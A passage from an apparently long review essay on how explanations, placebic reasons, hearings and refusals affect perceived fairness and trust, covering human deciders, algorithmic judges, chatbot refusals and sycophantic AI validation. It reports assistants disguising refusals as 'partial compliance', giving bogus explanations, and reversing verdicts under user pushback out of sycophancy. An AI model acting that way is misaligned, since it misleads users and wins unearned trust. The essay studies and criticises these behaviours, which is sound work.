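Explanations also made more difference after unfavourable outcomes. Bobocel and Zdaniuk connect this to research showing that people ask "why" mostly after something bad, unexpected or important happens. An applicant who wins the grant has little reason to wonder how the foundation chose her. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples of job applicants, totalling 3,481 people, and found that explanations improved perceived fairness more in real hiring than in laboratory studies.

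### Giving a reason and giving an adequate one

Shaw and his colleagues separated the *provision* of an explanation (whether the authority gives a reason at all) from its *adequacy* (how good the reason seems to the recipient). Two early studies by Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro show the difference. In one, business students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and the half who also read an excuse for it judged him fairer. In the other, students recalled a time when their own boss had turned down a request. Those who thought the explanation had been adequate remembered the boss as fairer and felt less anger.

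The recollections are weaker evidence, because people who liked their boss may have judged the explanation more generously. Jerald Greenberg avoided this problem by varying the explanations himself. He found that they worked better when they gave detailed information about how and why the authority had reached the decision, and also when the speaker showed concern for the recipient. These effects added up, so people reacted best to explanations that did both. This partly supports the fullest of the foundation's four letters.

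Adequacy in this research is the recipient's opinion, so it measures plausibility. Shapiro and colleagues (1994) found that people who thought an explanation adequate also tended to think the speaker sincere. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that recipients may treat a remorseful tone or steady eye contact as a sign that the reason itself is sound. From the start, researchers in the field warned managers not to assume that any explanation will do, or that an explanation can cover up a deception. The evidence supports the first warning, since people do reject poor explanations, but it is less reassuring about deception, because a detailed and considerate explanation can be rated highly adequate even if it is false.

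### How explanations backfire

A weak reason can be worse than none. Bobocel and Farrell (1996) found that people who read an inadequate excuse for a company's diversity policy thought the policy was less fair than people who read no explanation did.

Courtesy without a reason can also do harm. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004), in *When Social Accounts Backfire*, used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who received a polite or apologetic message before a low offer thought it less fair, accepted it less often and did more to punish the proposer than those who received no message. The researchers attributed these reactions to participants' suspicion that the message was manipulative.

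This is evidence against the letter that acknowledges the applicant's loss and then refuses her without a reason. It also seems to conflict with Greenberg's finding that concern for the recipient helped, but even Greenberg's less informative explanations gave some reason, whereas the messages in the ultimatum game gave none for the low offer. The proposer also profits from a low offer, as the principals did from overriding their agents, so an apology from either may invite more suspicion than one from a disinterested official.

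People who make excuses can lose some respect. Bobocel and colleagues (1998) asked participants to imagine that a manager had denied their request. Participants found the manager more likeable when he shifted responsibility to others, but also a weaker leader. Excuses also fail with some audiences. Davidson and Friedman (1998) described the mistreatment of a Black person to Black respondents and found that an excuse did not make it seem less unjust. They attributed this to the respondents identifying with the victim and having experienced injustice themselves.

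Even a convincing explanation can hurt the person who receives it, as a fair hearing can. In several hiring studies, rejected candidates who received adequate explanations became less confident in their own abilities. Ployhart and colleagues (1999) found that personal details in an explanation strengthened both its good and its bad effects. An AI assistant can easily add such details to every rejection letter.

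### The photocopier experiment

All of this suggests that people pay attention to what a reason contains. The best-known evidence that they sometimes don't is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Langer and her colleagues argued that people often follow a familiar script without attending to the content of what they hear. One such script is to comply when someone asks a favour and gives a reason.

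The researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library in New York and asked to go first. The basic request was "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" A second version added "because I have to make copies", a placebic reason, meaning one that gives no new information. A third version added "because I'm in a rush". In half the conditions, the experimenter had 20 pages instead of 5. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

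The placebic request contained no more information than the bare one, so people who attended to the content should have treated those two alike, while people following the script should have treated the placebic request like the one with a real reason.

| Request | Small favour: agreed | Large favour: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Placebic reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
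| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Only the real reason seemed to help with large favours, though that difference fell short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think about the reason once a request inconveniences them.

Popular accounts often leave out the results for large favours and report that any sentence with "because" in it will persuade people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled both sizes of favour in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* and found that 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with the placebic reason and 62.5 per cent with the real one. Agreement was therefore 12.5 points higher with the placebic reason than with none, but the standard error was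 about 11, so chance alone could easily produce that gap. For small favours alone, the gap was 33 points with a standard error of 14. That is larger than chance would usually produce, but it rests on five extra people saying yes.

Whether the effect disappears for large favours is just as uncertain. Showing that favour size matters requires evidence that the placebic reason increased compliance more for small favours than for large ones. Gelman estimates that difference at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 19.

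The design has other weaknesses. Nearly everyone agreed to a small favour when they heard the placebic reason, so the real reason could have raised agreement only slightly. The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages the other person had to copy, so people with long copying jobs were more likely to fall into the small-favour group. These people may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the inconvenience of waiting. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

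Langer and colleagues also tested written messages, which are closer to an assistant's letters. They posted a pointless questionnaire to people in Manhattan, with a cover letter from nobody in particular. When the letter had a form that the researchers thought typical of correspondence, such as a polite request with a signature, 55 per cent of physicians returned the questionnaire, against 32 per cent when the form was odd. People picked at random from the telephone directory showed no such preference, with return rates of 20 and 37 per cent respectively. The researchers suggested that physicians had a stronger habit of responding to that kind of letter because they had more experience with it. They developed this explanation partly after seeing the results, and each group had only about 20 people.

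### Folkes's objection

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier experiment with different reasons. If people respond only to the form of a request, a selfish reason should work as well as a sympathetic one. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared reasons within the speaker's control with the requests that Langer and colleagues had used. The controllable reasons again did worse, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In a fourth study, Folkes told 69 students to think about the requests, and their answers were also consistent with careful processing. She concluded that people pay attention to the reason they are given.

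Langer and colleagues replied that they saw no reason in Folkes's results to change their view that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That position is hard to refute and much weaker than the claim that made the experiment famous. Folkes's studies were only partial replications, so they do not show what would happen with the original wording and a larger sample.

Her results narrow what "mindless" can mean. People may listen closely enough to notice that "I don't want to wait" is selfish without noticing that "I have to make copies" explains nothing. If so, an assistant could give bland, empty reasons without provoking the objections that rude or self-serving ones would.

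### Empty reasons from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with backgrounds in information technology to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations, including salad for lunch.

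Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app supposedly used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was. On most questions about trust, the typical answer was the same for placebic and real explanations, and higher than with no explanation. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, compared with none in the group that didn't.

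Four out of ten people were persuaded in both groups, but samples this small would often match by chance. The results are compatible with real explanations persuading nearly 40 percentage points more people than placebic ones, or nearly 40 points fewer. On a rating scale, comparing two groups of ten would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five. Eiband and colleagues recognised the problem, so they described their results without testing them statistically and called for larger studies.

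Answers to their most direct question, whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, also point to a difference. Six people with real explanations agreed strongly, compared with three who had placebic ones and none who had no explanation. The placebic text did have some content, though. It told people that they would get the "best result" from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad gave the best possible result as their reason, so they may have been responding to that promise.

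To show that two explanations have the same effect, researchers must decide what difference would be too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, did this with 189 people, who learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security payments. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the person in the case the most money. Another group read an actual principle, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

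| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People with informative explanations did better on the test than people with placebic ones, who did no better than people with none. The two groups who received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though satisfaction is different from trust. The test of equivalence only just succeeded, and it failed for ratings of how much the explanations had helped, where informative explanations scored somewhat higher, but not reliably. Placebic explanations also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation, the comparison that would have shown a placebo effect.

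Other experiments have had mixed results on whether empty reasons help at all when software gives them. Shymanski and colleagues review several. Bingjie Liu (2021) found that placebic (empty) explanations increased trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for perceived bias in the moderation of online comments. Pias and colleagues, however, found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier.

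Explanations can lower trust in software. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers of very different accuracy, and adding an explanation did not increase reported trust in any of them. Explanations reduced trust in the most accurate classifier. For the classifier of middling accuracy, random explanations reduced trust, but explanations that reflected how it worked did not reliably do so.

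Language models now read some explanations too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two models to estimate the error in forecasts of a household's electricity use and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast. Neither explanation reliably improved accuracy. The mismatched explanation's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only suggestive, and it is not direct evidence about people.

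### Plausible reasons with no basis

An assistant is more likely to give a specific, convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision than to give an empty one. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) calls such reasons "bogus explanations". The researchers asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest, then showed them an AI's supposed predictions and let them change their answers. The researchers had rigged the predictions to be right half the time. For 40 people, each prediction came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

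Seven of these 40 people switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. A gap of three people is well within chance, so it is weak evidence that people saw through the explanations. On average, both groups switched in 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People who saw explanations had also spent longer on their first guesses, made before the AI's predictions appeared, and got more of them right, so they may have had less reason to switch.

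The same people reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people answered those questions, so this difference is uncertain too. If it is real, bogus explanations improved what people said about the AI without making them follow it.

The most telling result is that nobody mentioned a discrepancy in the explanations. Some praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, only two called the explanations implausible. Five more thought them plausible but doubted that the AI had enough information, and one noticed that the explanations contradicted each other. They judged whether the reasons made sense for a song contest, and few asked whether the AI could have used them.

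### When people read the reason

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner and colleagues found that many people barely read explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. In 44.8 per cent of cases, this second step took less than five seconds. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in an explanation shown to some participants, and 87 per cent of them did not follow it. A few may have read the instruction and refused, but the researchers concluded that the vast majority did not read every explanation in detail.

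In all of those trials, the AI had agreed with the person's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent 46 per cent less time on the second step when the AI agreed with them than when it did not. It is reasonable to skip an explanation when the AI confirms an answer you already have. These participants were not careless in general, since those who decided within two seconds were at least as accurate as those who took longer.

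Disagreement may therefore lead people to examine the content of an AI's suggestion, as a request for a large favour did at the photocopier. Bobocel and two colleagues proposed something similar for managers' explanations in 1997. They expected people with the motive and ability to think carefully to respond to the quality of the arguments, and everyone else to rely on cues such as the number of arguments or the speaker's expertise. This would also explain why Shaw and his colleagues found that explanations matter most after bad outcomes, even though the placebic reason at the photocopier failed with large favours. People who have lost something want a reason more, but an empty one is less likely to satisfy them.

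A statement that has only the form of a reason is thus most likely to be enough when little is at stake, the reader already agrees and nothing about the speaker seems suspicious. A refused grant applicant is in the opposite position, so she will probably read the letter closely and notice if the only reason given is that the foundation "had to choose among applications". But she could not tell from the letter whether the equipment limit was the real reason.

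## Experiments in which an AI decides or refuses

Most of the evidence so far concerns human deciders, and it may not apply to the grant applicant, who was refused by a program. If a hearing matters because it shows people their standing in a group, as Lind and Tyler thought, a program that belongs to no group may not be able to give them that standing. However, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites older experiments in which people liked a computer more when it flattered them, and rated a computer less harshly when that same computer asked for the rating. People may therefore respond to a program's courtesies even when they know it is a program.

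### A hearing before an algorithm

In 2020 Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 people, sampled to resemble US adults, a short story about a man named John Smith. John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and in every version he lost. The researchers randomly varied three features of the story:

- **The decider** was a human or an algorithm. The story described both as highly competent.
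- **The hearing** took place or did not. John either presented his case in person or had to rely on the written record. Before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story added that the algorithm could then evaluate his credibility and emotions.
- **The reasoning** was interpretable or opaque. It either followed a flowchart that anyone could check and rerun with different facts, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

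Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second study in 2021 repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Average change in fairness rating | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable instead of opaque | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the 2021 study, the human judge averaged 4.59 without a hearing and 4.95 with one, while the algorithm averaged 4.08 and 4.30. A hearing before the algorithm therefore made up a little under half of its deficit against a human who held no hearing, but it did not narrow the gap when the human held one too. An algorithm with both a hearing and interpretable reasoning scored about as high as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and think it could be practical, because hearings before a machine may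 be cheaper and many human decisions come without a hearing or a clear explanation.

The two studies provided no reliable evidence that a hearing helps an algorithm less than it helps a human, though the estimates lean that way. A hearing raised ratings by 0.13 for the algorithm and 0.47 for the human in the first study, and by 0.23 and 0.36 in the second. The average difference, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.09, which is at the edge of statistical significance. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, which probably made its effect look smaller than it was.

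In the interpretability experiment, participants read that John could follow the reasoning, but they never saw any of it themselves. They were responding to an assurance about the process, much like the foundation's "We considered your note carefully". The result is therefore limited evidence about the effect of rationales.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good chance to speak. In their analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27, understanding for 12 and the chance to speak for only 2. If that is right, an algorithm with a strong public record could close much of the gap without a hearing. But people who disliked the idea of a robot judge may have rated it lower on everything, and the researchers acknowledge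 that their analysis rests on a strong assumption they cannot verify.

They also acknowledge that designers could use these results to deceive people, either by holding long hearings that never change an outcome or by offering "faux explanations" that are soothing but untrue.

### A human who signs off

Adding a human reviewer may be easier than adding a hearing. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's notice for a seminar on the work, the human judge's review was either thorough or brief.

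Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, and viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. Human review, even when minimal, eliminated the fairness gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Suppose the foundation adds "A member of staff reviewed this decision" to every letter. The sentence would be true even if the employee spent only ten seconds on each case, and these results suggest that applicants would give the foundation as much credit for that as for an hour's review. A true statement can therefore win unearned trust if readers take it to mean more than it says.

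### Reasons for automated decisions

Henning and Langenbach tested written reasons directly in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). At the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, they recruited 4,250 people who matched the German population on age, gender and education. Each person read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate who had applied for a master's programme in psychology. The decision letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

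The letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, one told the mother only that there was no place for her child. A placebic version added that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations". A third gave the general rule that allocation depends on the capacity of the centres she chose. The last two gave the rule and applied it to her. The *causal* version said that her chosen centres had no places left, and the *counterfactual* version said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

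The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason, and how much lower automated decisions were still rated than human ones.

| Reason given | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Placebic | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
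| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. In the refugee and university cases, the remaining gap between automated and human decisions was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap persisted in the daycare case, where people also preferred the causal reason to the counterfactual one. The counterfactual letter may have seemed to blame the mother for choosing nearby centres.

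The placebic reason also raised ratings, for automated decisions as well as human ones. In Liu's 2021 experiment, by contrast, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had decided. In the university case, a human official who only cited the regulations was rated as highly as one who gave an individual reason.

Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves to keep the reasons comparable, so no algorithm made any of these decisions. Raters would have rated a false reason the same way if it had used the same words.

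### The limits of imagined cases

These court and public-office experiments measured what people say about someone else's imagined case. No participant lost bail or a daycare place, or spent ten minutes talking to a transcription program. A fairness rating for a fictional John Smith is much further from behaviour than the completed schedules and gifts of money in the voice experiments. In the Californian surveys, fairness was only weakly related to compliance.

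Imagined cases may understate how much reasons matter, because explanations improved perceived fairness more in real hiring than in laboratory studies. But they could easily overstate the value of a hearing before a machine, because participants were assured that the algorithm would consider what John said, whereas a real litigant would have to take that on trust.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed since Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in common use. If beliefs about accuracy cause much of the fairness gap, the gap could shrink as AI systems become better known and more capable. But both court studies published in 2026 found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones.

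### How a chatbot says no

Research on chatbot refusals gets somewhat closer to real use, because participants read the reply itself and rate it at once. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people a total of 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. One was a request for classic jokes, which a participant might imagine wanting for a light-hearted book or for use in offending people. GPT-4o had written a reply of each of these kinds in advance:

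- **Direct refusal:** the assistant declines and adds nothing.
- **Explanation:** it declines and says why.
- **Redirection:** it declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gives a vague or general reply without admitting that it is refusing.
- **Full compliance:** it answers the request.

People liked full compliance best, whatever motive the researchers had assigned them. Partial compliance came second and lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal, which people liked least. Explanations and redirections ranked between partial compliance and direct refusal, with explanations rated slightly higher than redirections, particularly on transparency.

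Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users safe without frustrating them. But they define it as creating an "illusion of compliance", and part of its appeal may be that users don't realise they have been refused. Suppose the grant applicant asks the assistant which rule her budget broke, and it replies with three friendly paragraphs on how to plan a research budget. She may leave satisfied and never ask a member of staff. A direct refusal would annoy her more, but she would know she still needed an answer.

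The transparency ratings are especially hard to reconcile with this recommendation. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how open the assistant had been about its decision-making. Partial compliance, which hid the refusal, lost less than half as many points on this question as direct refusal did, so participants rated it as more transparent.

Training does not necessarily push assistants towards partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, the programs that score replies during training, along with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and the nine language models they examined seldom used it. Reward models can therefore rank replies differently from users, perhaps to users' benefit in this case.

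When assistants refuse openly, they tend to give moral reasons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and most models objected that the request was wrong more often than they pleaded inability or cited their developer's rules. They softened their refusals mainly by offering safer alternatives, and less by expressing sympathy or apologising. Citing a developer's rules is a form of excuse, whereas an ethical objection presents the refusal as the assistant's own judgement and blames the user. If the findings about managers carry over, users should react worse to an ethical objection than to an excuse.

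An explanation may also lose its effect with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people read an assistant's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The assistant refused to answer none, two or four of them, and about half of the answers it gave were false. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also read that the assistant had found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

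| Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the gain with four refusals was small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot make up for an assistant that keeps failing to answer. Participants may instead have tired of the wording, since there were only two explanations and those who saw four refusals read each one twice.

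The researchers assigned these explanations, which did not describe how a model had handled the question. The rise from 1.23 to 1.91 therefore came from a stock phrase. But explanations did not improve people's overall opinion of the assistant.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate, although the refusals could have suggested that it was surer of the answers it did give.

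Nahar and colleagues expected some of this to depend on *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. It did not affect how much people preferred an answer to a refusal. But people with a high need for closure rated an assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than assistants that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be less likely to notice when such an assistant is wrong. Their accuracy ratings for true and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure.

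### Being open to persuasion

A user can often argue with an AI's refusal, but she gets a real hearing only if her arguments could change the decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that the legal right to be heard likewise requires a decider who could be persuaded. Someone who has already settled the matter cannot give a fair hearing, however politely they listen. But a judge can also be too easily persuaded, for example by siding with whoever spoke last or most eloquently.

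They tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. In each appeal the real judges had disagreed, so either outcome was defensible. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides, and the researchers randomly assigned these advocates to the parties. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as

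p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. A score of 0 means that the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them always won.

Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. A low win rate could mean that the judge has a firm view of the case, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and so chooses almost at random.

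To separate these, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should not affect the verdict. They also had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument only for the side it had ruled against. In one version the model saw the case afresh with that argument, and in the other it received the argument as a reply to its first answer. The table gives results for five of the judges.

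| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pair | Verdict changed by swapping order | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, case seen afresh | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

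Swapping the order changed GPT-5-nano's verdict more than half the time, even though the model looks the most independent in the first column. It also gave way to most one-sided arguments, so it was easy to sway, but the quality of the arguments had little to do with it. DeepSeek-chat was much steadier when the order changed and nearly always followed the stronger advocate. That isn't ideal either, because each advocate argued both sides at random, and a verdict that depends so heavily on the advocate cannot depend much on the case.

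The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most relevant to a user who argues back. It changed its verdict in 11 per cent of cases when it saw the argument afresh, but in 55 per cent when the argument came as a reply to its own answer. All four Claude set-ups showed this pattern, with increases of 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, as the quality of the arguments cannot explain it. An applicant who got her refusal reversed this way would have had uptake, since her reply changed the decision, but she would be wrong to conclude from the reversal that she had made a good case. Most of these judges date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

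Legal substance did have some influence. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of the two a summary of the arguments from the real case. The one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rate was only 51 to 68 per cent. The number of arguments also influenced some judges. Five set-ups reliably favoured the side that made more arguments, while three favoured the side that made fewer.

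Whether the models were moved by *good* arguments is harder to establish, because experts disagree about which arguments are good. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the same one as more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last.

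## Experiments on feeling heard and validated by an AI

Many people tell an assistant about a quarrel or a worry when it has no decision to make that their words could change, and they may still come away feeling heard. In the diary study *Generative Confidants* (2026), chatbots often told troubled users that their feelings were "completely normal" or "totally understandable", and a few participants wrote that they felt validated. Unlike diaries, experiments can show whether such wording produces that feeling and whether it affects trust.

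### Who wrote the message, and who seemed to

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave participants a reply written by either an AI or a person, and varied which of the two they named as its source. AI replies made participants feel more heard than human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out.

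People usually know when they are using an AI assistant, so the practical comparison is between AI text labelled as AI and human text labelled as human. If the label's negative effect cancels the advantage of the AI's text, the two should make people feel about equally heard. The human writers had no training in emotional support, though, so a good counsellor might have done better. The label also had less effect on people with a positive view of AI, so its effect could shrink as attitudes change.

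Later research mostly agrees that people like empathic replies written by AI. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) cite one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI over human writers, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. In *Do people want empathy from AI?*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human and an AI reply to an imagined misfortune or a real problem of their own. Participants preferred to hear from a human, but those who chose AI rated its replies as more empathetic and felt more heard. Some of the human replies came from crisis responders, so poor human writing is a less likely explanation here. Self-selection is a more serious problem, because the people who chose AI probably minded it least.

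### A kind message that costs nothing

Gueorguieva and colleagues also marked ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validation and advice, in 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support. Most AI replies followed one template. The model sometimes began by expressing feeling, then alternated between paraphrasing the person and validating their feelings, sometimes added encouragement, and then gave advice or information. The full template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the replies in the first sample and 60 to 83 per cent in a second. Human replies varied much more. People sometimes described similar experiences of their own, and they asked questions more often than the models did.

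A user learns little from a paraphrase and some validation if almost everyone gets them, as with the foundation's standard sentence about covering notes. This may help explain why an AI label changes how people receive the same words. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) showed 399 people descriptions of messages that someone had written with or without AI help. AI help made senders who apologised seem less warm, but it also made senders who blamed someone seem less cold. The label made the message weaker evidence of the sender's character in either direction, presumably because a person who lets software choose the words reveals less through them. The senders in these scenarios were people, so the result applies most directly to the foundation whose staff let an assistant write their sympathetic letters.

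Some users still infer a lot from such signals. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" before replying, and one participant said this helped them "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously". Others found the chatbot artificial, or thought a problem with a habit did not need so much empathy.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Most experiments on validation have studied something stronger than acknowledgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage.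 Forum users had judged against the poster in all the disputes. Participants then read an AI-written reply that either agreed with the forum or took the poster's side.

In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as the opposite.

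The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. "Moral trust" is belief in the AI's integrity, and "performance trust" is belief in its ability.

| Effect of taking the user's side | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, named source also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
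|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's views of the conflict were smaller but still present in the live chats, where participants knew the history and had their own opinions. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those whose AI had disapproved of their conduct, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose AI had taken their side. These results cover only intentions and practice messages, and nobody followed the live participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

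The extra trust in the live chats fits the definition of unearned trust. The researchers had fixed each chatbot's opinion before the user typed anything, so nothing the user said could have influenced it. They had also deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side might have a case. People trusted the approving chatbot more because its verdict favoured them. They also called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

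### What both chatbots were told to do

This is good evidence that endorsing users' conduct wins their trust, but it does not show whether acknowledging their feelings does too. According to a preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), both chatbots were instructed to "Maintain a polite, respectful, and empathic tone", with acknowledging the user's feelings as an example. The experiment therefore compared acknowledgement plus approval with acknowledgement plus disapproval, and no group talked to a chatbot that ignored their feelings.

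The study also had no neutral group, so the gap in trust could come from people liking approval or disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. People could also mistake acknowledgement for approval, such as when a reply recognises how hurt someone feels without saying whether they are right.

The first experiment comes closer to separating manner from agreement, because half of the replies used a warm, informal style with phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". The preprint's estimates imply the following differences in moral trust, compared with a machine-like reply that disapproved:

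| | Machine-like style | Warm style |
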